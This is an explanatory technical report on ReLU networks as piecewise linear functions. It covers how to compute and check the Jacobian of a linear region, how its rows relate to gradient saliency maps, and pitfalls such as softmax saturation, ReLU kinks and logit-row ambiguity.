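# The Jacobian of a Neural Network's Linear Regions as a Sensitivity Measure, and Its Relation to Saliency Maps

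## Linear regions, Jacobians and saliency maps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. People who use a network often want to know how a score depends on each input. For networks built from a unit called the ReLU, this can be answered exactly for small enough changes, because the network matches a linear formula around almost any input. The coefficients of that formula form a table called the Jacobian, which gives the response of each output to a small change in each input. One row of the table, drawn as a picture, is the simplest kind of saliency map.

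### Networks made of straight pieces

An affine map extends the school formula y = ax + c to many variables: multiply each input by a weight, add up the results, then add a constant, the bias. A layer of a network computes several such sums from the same inputs. In matrix notation the layer is Ax + c, where A holds one row of weights per sum and c holds the biases. (Strictly, a linear map has no constant term, but the literature says "linear" for both.)

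Composing affine maps only produces another affine map. For example, passing Ax + c through a second layer with weights A′ and biases c′ gives A′Ax + (A′c + c′). A network therefore needs a nonlinear function between its layers. A ReLU network uses the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A feedforward ReLU network alternates affine maps with ReLUs applied to each resulting number, starting with an affine map and ending with one that produces the outputs. The ReLUs are the hidden units.

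About the smallest example appears in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It has one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

If x is below 1, then 1 − x is positive and the unit is on, so f(x) = 1 − (1 − x) = x. If x is 1 or more, the unit is off and f(x) = 1. The graph has slope 1 up to the point (1, 1) and is flat after it. The function's only nonlinearity is the switch between these two linear formulas at x = 1.

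Larger networks work the same way. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off. When this pattern is fixed, each unit that is on multiplies its incoming number by 1, and each unit that is off multiplies it by 0. Both operations are affine, so the whole network is a chain of affine maps, which collapses into a single affine map, Wx + b. (The next section shows this in matrix form.) *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) for this reason described a ReLU network as an exponential number of linear models that share parameters.

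### Linear regions

A linear region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. The network computes a single affine function, its local linear model, on each region.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three units each, and no biases. With a letter for each unit, the network is:

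- first layer: p = max(0, x), q = max(0, y), r = max(0, −y)
- second layer: s = max(0, q − p − r), t = max(0, q), u = max(0, r)
- output: s − t + u

For the input x = 1, y = 3, the first layer gives p = 1, q = 3, r = 0, the second gives s = 2, t = 3, u = 0, and the output is −1. Units p, q, s and t are on. The first layer has this pattern only when x > 0 and y > 0. Under those conditions q − p − r equals y − x, so unit s is on only when y > x. The remaining units add no further conditions, so the region is the wedge where x is positive and y is larger than x. Inside it the output is (y − x) − y = −x, which does not depend on y.

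The same procedure gives all the regions that have any area:

| Inputs | Units on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | q, s, t | 0 |
| x > 0, y > x | p, q, s, t | −x |
| 0 < y ≤ x | p, q, t | −y |
| x > 0, y < 0 | p, r, u | −y |
| x ≤ 0, y < 0 | r, u | −y |

Two more patterns occur, but only along the line y = 0. Six units could produce 2⁶ = 64 patterns, but this network has seven because the units constrain one another. For example, units q and t are always on or off together.

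Every one of these regions is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, and the reason carries over to networks of any size. A first-layer unit switches where its affine sum crosses zero, so "this unit is on" is a linear inequality in the inputs. Once the first-layer pattern is settled, the sums that enter the second layer are affine functions of the original inputs too, so each second-layer unit contributes one more linear inequality, and so on through the layers. A linear inequality keeps everything on one side of a flat border. If two points are both on the kept side, so is the straight segment between them, and this remains true when many inequalities hold at once. Two inputs with the same pattern therefore share it, and the same W and b, with every blend of the two. (Stargalla and colleagues reserve "polytope" for bounded shapes and call the general case a polyhedron.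 Much of the literature on networks uses "polytope" for both.)

The border of a single deep unit, however, can bend. In the example, unit s switches along y = x where x is positive and along y = 0 where x is negative, so its border bends at x = 0, where unit p switches. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call these borders "bent hyperplanes" and show that, for almost any choice of weights, such a border bends only where it meets the border of a unit in an earlier layer.

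The term "linear region" can also mean a maximal connected set of inputs on which the function is linear, regardless of which units are on. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines it this way, as does recent work such as *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Under this definition, the regions in the last three rows of the table merge, because they touch and the network computes −y on all of them. The merged region isn't convex, because it contains (−4, −1) and (4, 3) but not their midpoint (0, 1), where the output is 0. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use, and the count for this small network ranges from three to seven depending on the definition.

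*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) states a theorem that every polytope has a different linear function. Hanin and Rolnick pointed out exceptions. If all the units in one layer are off, the output is constant regardless of the earlier layers, so many patterns share the same function. Particular weights can also make two neighbouring functions coincide. They also proved that for typical weights most patterns do have their own gradient. Here "linear region" keeps the first meaning, the set of inputs that share a pattern. The choice of meaning doesn't affect the formula at an input inside a region, but it does affect how far the formula applies, because W and b can be the same in two neighbouring polytopes.

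All of this also holds for networks without the plain layered design. Wei and colleagues include convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across an image, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They also include batch normalisation, a rescaling step that becomes affine once training ends and its statistics are frozen. Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several numbers, also works if the pattern records which number was the largest.

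Piecewise linear models are older than deep learning, and *Piecewise linear neural networks and deep learning* (Tao, Li and Huang, 2022) traces them to a representation published in 1977. The study of linear regions in neural networks grew out of attempts to explain why deep ReLU networks do better than shallow ones. In 2013 Pascanu and colleagues showed that a deep network can cut its input space into exponentially more regions than a shallow network with as many units. Montúfar and colleagues sharpened the count a year later. They also displayed the weight matrix of a single region to see what a hidden unit responds to in a given example, which is already close to a saliency map. A later section covers how many regions trained networks really have. By 2020 researchers were studying the local formulas for their own sake. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth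 and colleagues, 2020) extracts them from trained networks as "local linear models" and applies the method to credit risk in home lending.

### Derivatives, gradients and the Jacobian

The derivative of a function at a point is its slope there, or the change in the output per unit of small change in the input. The bent line above has a derivative of 1 to the left of the corner and 0 to the right, and it has no derivative at the corner.

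The partial derivative of a function with respect to one input is its slope as that input varies and the others stay fixed. The gradient of an output is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to all the inputs. A network with d inputs and n outputs has n gradients, each of length d. The Jacobian is the n × d matrix whose rows are these gradients, so the entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j.

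The Jacobian of an affine function Wx + b is W, because raising input j by δ raises output i by W_ij·δ. A network is affine inside a linear region, so its Jacobian there is the matrix W of the local linear model, and row i is the gradient of output i (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020, *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*). In the wedge of the two-input example, W is the single row (−1, 0). A handwritten-digit classifier that takes 28 by 28 pixel images has 784 inputs and ten outputs, so its Jacobian has 7,840 entries and b has ten.

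A ReLU network's tangent matches its graph exactly until the input reaches the border of its region. This is an advantage over functions with curved graphs, whose tangents diverge from the graph as soon as the input moves away from the point of contact. The derivative may not exist on the border, as at the corner of the bent line, but borders take up no volume in the input space.

### Logits, softmax and saliency maps

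A classifier's last affine map produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so logits of 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Softmax is nonlinear, so the probabilities are not affine on a region even though the logits are. The exact statements above therefore apply to the logits.

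A saliency map is a picture or list that scores each input feature by its importance to one output. The gradient saliency map takes those scores from one row of the Jacobian: for the digit classifier, the 784 numbers in the row for "four", laid out again as a 28 by 28 image. Sattelberg and colleagues drew such pictures for four trained digit networks and remarked that they resemble simple forms of saliency mapping. The resemblance is no accident, since a simple gradient map is that row, sometimes with the signs removed. (Gradient explanations have a history of their own, which comes later.)

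### Sensitivity and contribution

"Importance" in that definition can mean either sensitivity or contribution. A linear model shows the difference. Let y = 3x + 2, and let x be 4. The sensitivity is the slope, 3, which is how much y rises for each unit added to x. The contribution is the slope times the value of x, 3 × 4 = 12, which is 12 of the total of 14, with the other 2 coming from the constant. At x = 0 the contribution is zero, but the sensitivity is still 3. A change of units also affects the two differently. If x is a distance in kilometres, rewriting the model in metres reduces the sensitivity to 0.003 but leaves the contribution unchanged.

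Contribution and sensitivity can rank two inputs in opposite order. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a model of the capital that two investments will have produced after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. If an investor puts 20,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the contributions are 21,000 and 10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first investment. But the sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into the second. Both rankings are correct, the first for explaining where the capital comes from and the second for deciding where to invest more.

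Papers use the terms "local" and "global" attribution inconsistently. *Towards better understanding* calls the gradient "local" and gradient times input "global", while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) swaps these labels for a linear model. "Sensitivity" for the gradient and "contribution" for gradient times input are safer terms.

A plain gradient map shows how sensitive the output is to each input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) warns that sensitivity analysis explains a variation of the function but not the function's value. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) demonstrates this limitation in a regression experiment. For three inputs with linear effects, the gradient was consistently close to 1, so it could not show how much each input contributed to an individual prediction.

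Multiplying the gradient by the input can also miss an input's effect, because the constant term in a network's local formula can account for much of the output. In the earlier bent-line example, at x = 2, the unit is off and the local linear model is 0·x + 1. The sensitivity to x and the slope-times-value contribution of x are both zero, and the whole output comes from the constant term b. Yet if x had been 0, the output would have been 0. *Axiomatic Attribution* counts this against gradients as explanations, on the principle that an input should get some credit if changing it alters the prediction. The zero is still correct as a slope, since a small change in x at x = 2 doesn't change the output.

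## Computing the Jacobian for a given input

Running the network once on an input shows which units are on. Multiplying the weight matrices together, with the off units set to zero, then gives the matrix W of the local linear model. Automatic differentiation, which also computes gradients during training, computes the same matrix without writing out that product. Both methods give the exact Jacobian at almost every input. Most failures come from a layer left in training mode, a softmax left on, or an input exactly on the border of a region.

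### W and b from the layers

Take a network with three affine maps, where layer k has weights Aₖ and biases cₖ, and with ReLUs after the first two. At a given input, let D₁ be a square matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each first-layer unit that is on, a 0 for each unit that is off, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by D₁ keeps the numbers of the on units and erases the others, which is what the ReLUs do at this input. With D₂ doing the same for the second layer, the output is

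f(x) = A₃D₂(A₂D₁(A₁x + c₁) + c₂) + c₃

Multiplying out the brackets gives Wx + b, with

W = A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁

b = A₃D₂A₂D₁c₁ + A₃D₂c₂ + c₃

So W is the product of the weight matrices, with the first layer on the right and a 0/1 mask between each adjacent pair. Each bias vector passes through all the later layers, and b is the sum of the results. The vectors c₁, c₂ and c₃ are fixed after training, but b differs between regions because the masks do. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) gives the formula for any depth and also covers the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant. That constant replaces the 0 on the mask's diagonal. The explanation tools OpenBox and Aletheia, discussed later in this report, use the same formula.

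This W is the Jacobian, because any change δ too small to alter the pattern changes the output by exactly Wδ:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = (W(x + δ) + b) − (Wx + b) = Wδ

The chain rule of calculus leads to the same product. A ReLU has slope 1 where it is on and 0 where it is off, so each mask is the Jacobian of one layer of ReLUs, as Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *SpecXAI*. (For smooth activations the diagonal holds other slopes, as in Moon (2025), *From Black-Box to White-Box*, and the result is a derivative but no longer an exact local formula.)

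Stopping the product at a hidden layer gives the local formulas of that layer's units. *Switched Linear Projections and Inactive State Sensitivity for Deep Neural Network Interpretability* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2019) computed such formulas for units in a digit classifier and found that on average only 17% of its units were on for a given image. We can drop the rows and columns of off units from the product, so the matrices we multiply are often much smaller than the stored ones.

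Other common layers fit the formula once they are written as matrices, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) work through them one by one in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*. A convolution is a large matrix of mostly zeros. For example, sliding a 2 by 2 set of weights over a 4 by 4 image in steps of two is the same as multiplying the flattened image by a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns, where every row holds the same four weights in different places. A residual connection adds the identity matrix to the matrix of the layers it skips.

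Saliency maps use only W, but b can also matter for classification. Li and colleagues tested how much it matters by classifying images with Wx alone and with b alone. On handwritten digits, a small network scored 98.2% with both terms, 97.9% with Wx alone and 18.3% with b alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the larger VGG16 network scored 91.2% with both terms, 37.8% with Wx alone and 85.7% with b alone. They trace the difference to batch normalisation, whose constants end up in b. Images can be classified from b alone because b depends on the masks, and so on which units the image switched on.

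### A worked example

Later sections return to this network, which has two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)
- h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂)
- y₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃
- y₂ = −h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + 0.5

At x = (3, 1), the inputs to the three ReLUs are 2, 2 and −1, so the activation pattern is on, on, off. The hidden values are 2, 2 and 0, and the outputs are 6 and 0.5.

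In matrix form, A₁ has rows (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2), and c₁ is (0, −2, 0). A₂ has rows (2, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1), and c₂ is (0, 0.5). The mask D₁ has 1, 1, 0 on its diagonal, so D₁A₁ is A₁ with its last row set to zero. Multiplying by A₂ gives the first row of W:

2·(1, −1) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, −1)

and the second:

−1·(1, −1) + 1·(1, 1) = (0, 2)

The only nonzero hidden bias is the −2 of h₂, which reaches both outputs with weight 1. Adding c₂ gives b = (−2, −1.5).

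| Output | Gradient row | Bias | Wx + b at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (3, −1) | −2 | 9 − 1 − 2 = 6 |
| y₂ | (0, 2) | −1.5 | 0 + 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

x₁ is connected to y₂ through both h₁ and h₂, but the two effects cancel, which gives the 0 in the second row. Raising x₁ raises h₁ and h₂ equally, and y₂ subtracts one and adds the other.

### Rows, columns and single products

For a network with d inputs and n outputs, there are four ways to get at W:

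| Method | Result of one step | Cost of the whole Jacobian | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked matrix product | all of W | like n backward or d forward passes, depending on the order | small, fully connected networks |
| Backward pass | one row | n passes | few outputs |
| Forward pass | one column | d passes | few inputs |
| Product with a vector | response to one direction, or gradient of one mix of outputs | (not computed) | large networks |

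The amount of computation needed to form W explicitly depends heavily on the order in which the matrices are multiplied. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, one forward pass takes 89,400 multiplications. Building W from the output end takes 884,000, because the intermediate result never has more than ten rows. Building it from the input end takes 8.6 million, though it also produces the local formulas of all the hidden units.

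A backward pass, also called reverse mode or backpropagation, starts with a row that picks out one output and multiplies it by one layer at a time. For y₁ in the example, (1, 0) becomes (2, 1, −1) after A₂, then (2, 1, 0) after the mask, then (3, −1) after A₁. Each step only multiplies a row by a matrix, so the pass takes little computation. *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (Kakade and Lee, 2018) cites a theorem that, for programs made of additions and multiplications, computing the output and all its partial derivatives takes at most five times as long as computing the output alone, regardless of the number of inputs. A saliency map of one class needs only one backward pass.

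In forward mode, each pass starts from one input and works towards the outputs. For x₁, the vector (1, 0) becomes (1, 1, −1) after A₁, then (1, 1, 0), and finally (3, 0), which is the first column of W. The digit classifier would need 784 of these passes, compared with ten backward passes. A network that draws a large picture from three settings would need only three forward passes, but one backward pass for every pixel.

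Many questions can be answered without the full matrix. If the input moves in a direction u, the outputs change at the rate Wu, which can be computed in one forward pass. In the example, u = (1, 1) gives (2, 2). One backward pass gives the gradient of any weighted sum of outputs. Starting the backward pass from (1, −1) gives (3, −3), the gradient of y₁ − y₂, which shows how the difference between the two class scores changes with each input.

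In a piecewise linear network, Wu can also be computed without differentiation software. Balestriero and Baraniuk run the network at x, freeze its masks, and run the frozen network on u and on an input of all zeros. The frozen network outputs Wu + b for u and b for the zeros, so the difference is Wu. (Their printed equation uses a different pair of runs and has a sign error, with u − x where x − u is needed, but their implementation takes the difference described here.) Across 13 architectures, this method was on average about twice as fast as the fastest alternative. In their tests with 400 by 400 colour images and 1,000 outputs, building the full Jacobian ran out of memory. W alone would have 480 million entries, and running many backward passes in parallel requires storing intermediate results for all of them.

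### Checking the result

The first check is that Wx + b equals the network's output, up to rounding. This check is useful only if b is calculated independently. Many implementations set b to f(x) − Wx, which makes the check pass even when W is wrong. Druc and colleagues give a second way to calculate b, which is to multiply each bias in the network by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias and add the products. For y₁, those derivatives are 2, 1 and 0 for the hidden biases and 1 for its own output bias, so b is 2·0 + 1·(−2) + 0·0 + 1·0 = −2, as before. Another option is to test the same W and b at a second input with the same activation pattern.

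The second check, by finite differences, is to change one input by a small step, rerun the network, and divide the change in each output by the step. In the example, raising x₁ from 3 to 3.1 moves y₁ from 6 to 6.3 and leaves y₂ at 0.5, so the slopes are 3 and 0. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 gives slopes of −1 and 2. The two pairs match the columns of W exactly.

A linear region has no curvature, so a larger step adds no approximation error and reduces the effect of rounding. For a curved function, a smaller step improves the approximation until rounding error dominates. Near the value 6, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000005 apart, so rounding can put the measured slope off by tenths with a step of 0.000001, but only by a few millionths with a step of 0.1. The step must still stay inside the region. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 switches h₃ on at 1.5, which changes the measured slope of y₁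 from −1 to −2. Comparing the activation patterns before and after the step shows whether it crossed a border.

### Layers that change the answer

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each number and divides by a standard deviation, and it is affine only while both are frozen. In training mode it computes them from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images, and the division is no longer affine. For example, in a batch of two, normalising any two different numbers gives 1 and −1 (ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero), so the slope is 0, although it can be large when the mean and standard deviation are frozen.

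Dropout switches off random units on every training pass, so a Jacobian computed with dropout on describes a randomly thinned network and changes from run to run. Putting the network in evaluation mode fixes both problems. A quick test is to run the same input twice, in different batches, and compare the outputs.

Max pooling needs no such fix, because it is piecewise linear. Its matrix has a single 1 in each row, at the position of the largest number in the pool. The other numbers in that pool have no effect on the output, so Szymanski and colleagues count their units as inactive even when their ReLUs are on. W can change when a different number becomes the largest in its pool, even if no ReLU switches, so the activation pattern has to record which number is largest in each pool.

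If a softmax is left on the end of the network, the Jacobian contains the gradients of probabilities instead of logits. With two classes, the gradient of the first probability is p₁p₂ times the difference between the two logit rows. If y₁ and y₂ are logits, then at (3, 1) p₁ is about 0.996 and p₁p₂ is about 0.004, so the row for the first class changes from (3, −1) to roughly (0.012, −0.012). The entries shrink because p₁ is already close to 1. The logit is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but the probability is equally sensitive to both. The first check catches this mistake if b is computed from the bias derivatives, because Wx + b is then about 0.02 instead of 0.996.

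### Inputs on a boundary

At the input (2, 1), the sum entering h₃ is exactly 0. The gradient of y₁ is (3, −1) on the side where h₃ is off and (4, −3) on the side where it is on. The derivative doesn't exist at the border, but software still returns a matrix because it assigns the ReLU a slope at 0. Any value from 0 to 1 is defensible for a single ReLU, and most software uses 0, according to the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024). Here a slope of 0 gives (3, −1), the gradient on the side where h₃ is off.

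The returned value can also be wrong where the derivative does exist. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Consider the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For positive x, the first term is x and the second is 0. For negative x, the first term is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x, which the minus sign turns back into x. So f(x) = x everywhere, and the slope is 1 everywhere. If the software assigns the ReLU a slope of s at 0, the chain rule gives s for the first term and −s·(−1) = s for the second, for a total of 2s. With s = 0, the computed slope at 0 is 0 instead of 1. Kakade and Lee report this result for both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most widely used libraries at the time.

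Setting s to ½ would correct the slope for this function but not for others. Kakade and Lee point to ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x. Its computed slope at 0 is s² + s, which is 1 only if s is about 0.618. The problem arises because automatic differentiation works on programs, and one function can have many programs, as Bolte and Pauwels (2020) explain in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*. They wrote the ReLU in three equivalent ways, and TensorFlow gave slopes of 0, 1 and ½ at 0. Ties in a maximum cause a similar problem. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) subtracts two equivalent programs for the largest of four numbers. The result is always 0, but PyTorch can return a nonzero derivative.

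The first check misses the error in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0, because 0·0 + 0 is the correct output there. Finite differences catch it, because the outputs at −0.1 and 0.1 differ by 0.2, which gives a slope of 1.

Such errors are confined to a set of inputs with no volume. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, call the masked product the "formal Jacobian" to distinguish it from the true one. Berner, Elbrächter and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks*, proved that the two agree at almost every input, whatever slope the software assigns at 0. Their proof goes through the network layer by layer:

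- Where the sum entering a unit is positive, the unit's output equals the sum, so the two have the same slope.
- Where the sum is negative, the output is 0 and so is its slope.
- Where the sum is exactly 0, a standard result applies: a function whose steepness is bounded has slope 0 at almost every point of a set on which it is constant. Both the sum and the output therefore have slope 0 at almost all of these points, and multiplying by s makes no difference.

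Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) show in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* that an earlier layer can send a whole area of inputs to 0, the only point where a ReLU has no derivative. The guarantee therefore needs a proof. In the six-unit network from the previous section, unit t computes max(0, q), and q is 0 whenever y is negative, so t receives exactly 0 across half the plane. The computed Jacobian is still correct there, because q has slope 0 and any s times 0 is 0. Lee and colleagues extend the guarantee to nearly all functions used in deep learning.

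"Almost every input" covers a point picked at random, but real inputs can be exceptions. In a network without biases, an all-black image coded as zeros sends exactly 0 to every first-layer ReLU. A patch of black pixels has the same effect in a convolution without biases, unless a normalisation layer shifts the result. Rounding also produces zeros where exact arithmetic would not. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) found that at 32-bit precision the choice of s changed the output of backpropagation about half the time. The experiment used training gradients, which combine many examples and so have many more chances to hit a zero than a Jacobian at one input.

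The simplest safeguard is to check whether any sum entering a ReLU is 0. *LipBaB* (2021), which computes the steepest slope of a network, treats the Jacobian as defined only if none is. That is stricter than necessary, as unit t shows, but it is easy to test. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves that, for almost every choice of weights and biases, the matrix returned when some sums are 0 is still the Jacobian of a neighbouring region or a weighted average of several such Jacobians. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is an exception because both its units switch at the same point.

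Kakade and Lee also give an algorithm that avoids the wrong answers, under mild conditions on how the library codes its functions, using at most about six times the computation of running the program. It picks a random direction and uses the slopes that apply just beyond the input in that direction. One can roughly approximate this by recomputing W a few times, each time adding a tiny amount of random noise to the input. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at 0, every draw gives 1, so the 0 returned without noise is wrong. At (2, 1) in the worked example, some draws give (3, −1) for y₁ and others give (4, −3), because the function itself has a corner there.

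## Reading the rows, columns and norms

The Jacobian of the example network at the input (3, 1) has the rows (3, −1) for y₁ and (0, 2) for y₂. A row shows how one output responds to each input, and a column shows how each output responds to one input. A norm reduces the matrix to a single number that describes the response to either an average input step or the worst one. All of these depend on which output we differentiate and which units we use for the inputs, and it is easy to make both choices without noticing.

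### Rows, columns and steps

Rows are useful for studying one output, such as a particular class score, and columns for studying one input. The column for x₂ is (−1, 2), so raising x₂ lowers the first output and raises the second by twice as much. *Poppy* (2026) uses columns to study networks that estimate, from a single photograph, which way each visible surface faces. It picks one pixel, computes a column for each of its three colour channels, and maps how strongly the estimate at every location responds to that pixel.

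When several inputs change together, their effects add up: multiplying the Jacobian J by the step δ = (0.2, 0.1) gives the joint change Jδ = (0.5, 0.2). Effects can also cancel. The step (0.1, 0.3) leaves y₁ exactly where it was, although y₁ responds to both inputs separately. In a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 783 independent directions leave any given logit unchanged, so large entries in a row don't guarantee that changing those inputs together will matter. (These predictions are exact only while the step stays inside the region.)

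The length of a row is the largest change that a step of length 1 can produce in that output. A step δ changes the output by the dot product of the row g and δ, which equals |g|·|δ|·cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. For a given step length, this is largest when the step points along the row, because cos θ is then 1. The row for y₁ is (3, −1), so its length is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16. Dividing the row by its length gives the step (0.95, −0.32), which raises y₁ by about 3.16.

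This assumes that we measure steps by their straight-line length. If instead each input may move by up to 1, y₁ rises most when x₁ goes up by 1 and x₂ goes down by 1. It then rises by 4, the sum of the absolute values in the row. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use this measure when they bound how steep a network can get near an input. Dirksen and colleagues consider it especially relevant for images, because people can't see a tiny change to every pixel. The two measures differ more as the number of inputs grows. For a row of 784 entries of equal size, the sum of absolute values is 28 times the row's straight-line length.

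### Average and worst-case steps

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, here √(9 + 1 + 0 + 4) ≈ 3.74. It measures the response to random noise. Let the entries of δ be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance ε. Output i changes by the sum of J_ij·δ_j over all inputs j, and the average of its square is

E[(Σⱼ J_ij δⱼ)²] = Σⱼ Σₖ J_ij J_ik E[δⱼδₖ] = ε Σⱼ J_ij²

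The last step works because E[δⱼδₖ] is ε when j and k are the same input and 0 when they differ. Adding up the outputs gives

E‖Jδ‖² = ε‖J‖_F²

With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on both inputs, ε is 0.01, so the average squared change is 0.14 and a typical change is about 0.37.

The largest singular value of J is the greatest length that Jδ can have when δ has length 1, so it measures the worst case. It can be found by hand by multiplying J by its transpose, which gives a matrix with rows (10, −2) and (−2, 4). Its eigenvalues are about 10.61 and 3.39, and their square roots, 3.26 and 1.84, are the singular values of J. The worst step of length 1 is about (0.88, −0.47), which moves the outputs by about (3.12, −0.94).

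The average-case number, 3.74, is larger than the worst-case number, 3.26, because they refer to steps of different sizes. The worst-case number is for a step of length 1, while a Gaussian step with variance 1 in each of two inputs has a typical length of √2. Per unit of length, the average-case response is 3.74/√2 ≈ 2.65. In a network with thousands of inputs this correction is large, so it's a mistake to compare the two norms directly.

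The squared Frobenius norm is also the sum of the squared singular values (10.61 + 3.39 = 14). One strong direction can therefore give the same norm as many moderate ones, and *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) cautions that a sizable Frobenius norm doesn't ensure any response in a particular direction. *Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026), a paper about consciousness, counts the directions that matter with an effective rank, which is the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers. For the example this is 196/124 ≈ 1.6, out of a maximum of 2.

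Both norms can be estimated without computing the full matrix. Averaging ‖Jv‖² over random vectors v with variance 1 estimates the squared Frobenius norm. This takes one forward pass per vector, and *Sensitivity Shaping* uses only five vectors. To estimate the largest singular value, one can multiply a vector by J, then by its transpose, rescale it, and repeat until it converges. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) used random vectors to examine models that predict how a scene will change after an action. In every task, the model trained on noisy images had a smaller Frobenius norm than the one trained without noise.

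For a single output, the Jacobian has only one row, and both norms equal the length of that row.

### Logit, difference or probability

A classifier has several outputs we can differentiate, and their gradients can be very different. The right-hand column of this table shows what happens to each one after a change, explained below, that doesn't affect any predictions.

| Target at (3, 1) | Gradient | After adding 5x₂ to both logits |
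|---|---|---|
| Logit y₁ | (3, −1) | (3, 4) |
| Logit y₂ | (0, 2) | (0, 7) |
| Difference y₁ − y₂ | (3, −3) | (3, −3) |
| Probability of class 1 | (0.012, −0.012) | (0.012, −0.012) |

The probability gradient is tiny because softmax is saturated here, with class 1 already at about 0.996. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative for any number of classes. If gᵢ is the row of logit i and pᵢ its probability, their result amounts to

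gradient of p_c = p_c·(g_c − Σᵢ pᵢgᵢ)

The sum is the probability-weighted average of all the rows. When p_c is close to 1, that average nearly equals g_c, so the bracket is close to zero. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor p_c but leaves the bracket, so it doesn't help when the prediction is confident. The usual training loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so it has the same problem. *Neural Expansion* (2026) proves that the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits has length at most √2·(1 − p), which is less than 0.006 when p is 0.996.

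A small gradient correctly describes the sensitivity of the probability itself, since raising x₁ by 0.1 moves the probability by only about 0.001. But it's a poor basis for ranking inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that noise, such as random variation in training, can easily swamp a gradient close to zero.

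Their main argument is against logit rows. Suppose we add the same function s(x) to every logit. The factor e^(s(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax, so the probabilities, predictions and loss stay the same at every input. But every row of the logit Jacobian changes by the gradient of s.

In the example network, two extra hidden units are enough to do this. One computes ReLU(x₂) and connects to both outputs with weight 5, and the other computes ReLU(−x₂) and connects to both with weight −5. Together they add 5x₂ to each logit and (0, 5) to each row of the Jacobian. At (3, 1) the logits go from 6 and 0.5 to 11 and 5.5, still 5.5 apart. But in the row for y₁, x₂ changes from the weaker input, which lowers the score, to the stronger input, which raises it. The Frobenius norm also rises from 3.74 to 8.60, and the largest singular value from 3.26 to 8.21.

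The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so Lerma and Lucas note that two training runs could end with the same probabilities and very different logit rows. It is less clear how often this happens, since the logit rows of ordinary networks tend to look orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that these rows partly reflect an implicit model of what the images in each class look like. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to strengthen or weaken that implicit model. Accuracy stayed within six percentage points of the ordinary network's 78%, but the gradient pictures became clearer when the implicit model improved and noisier when it got worse. They advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier.

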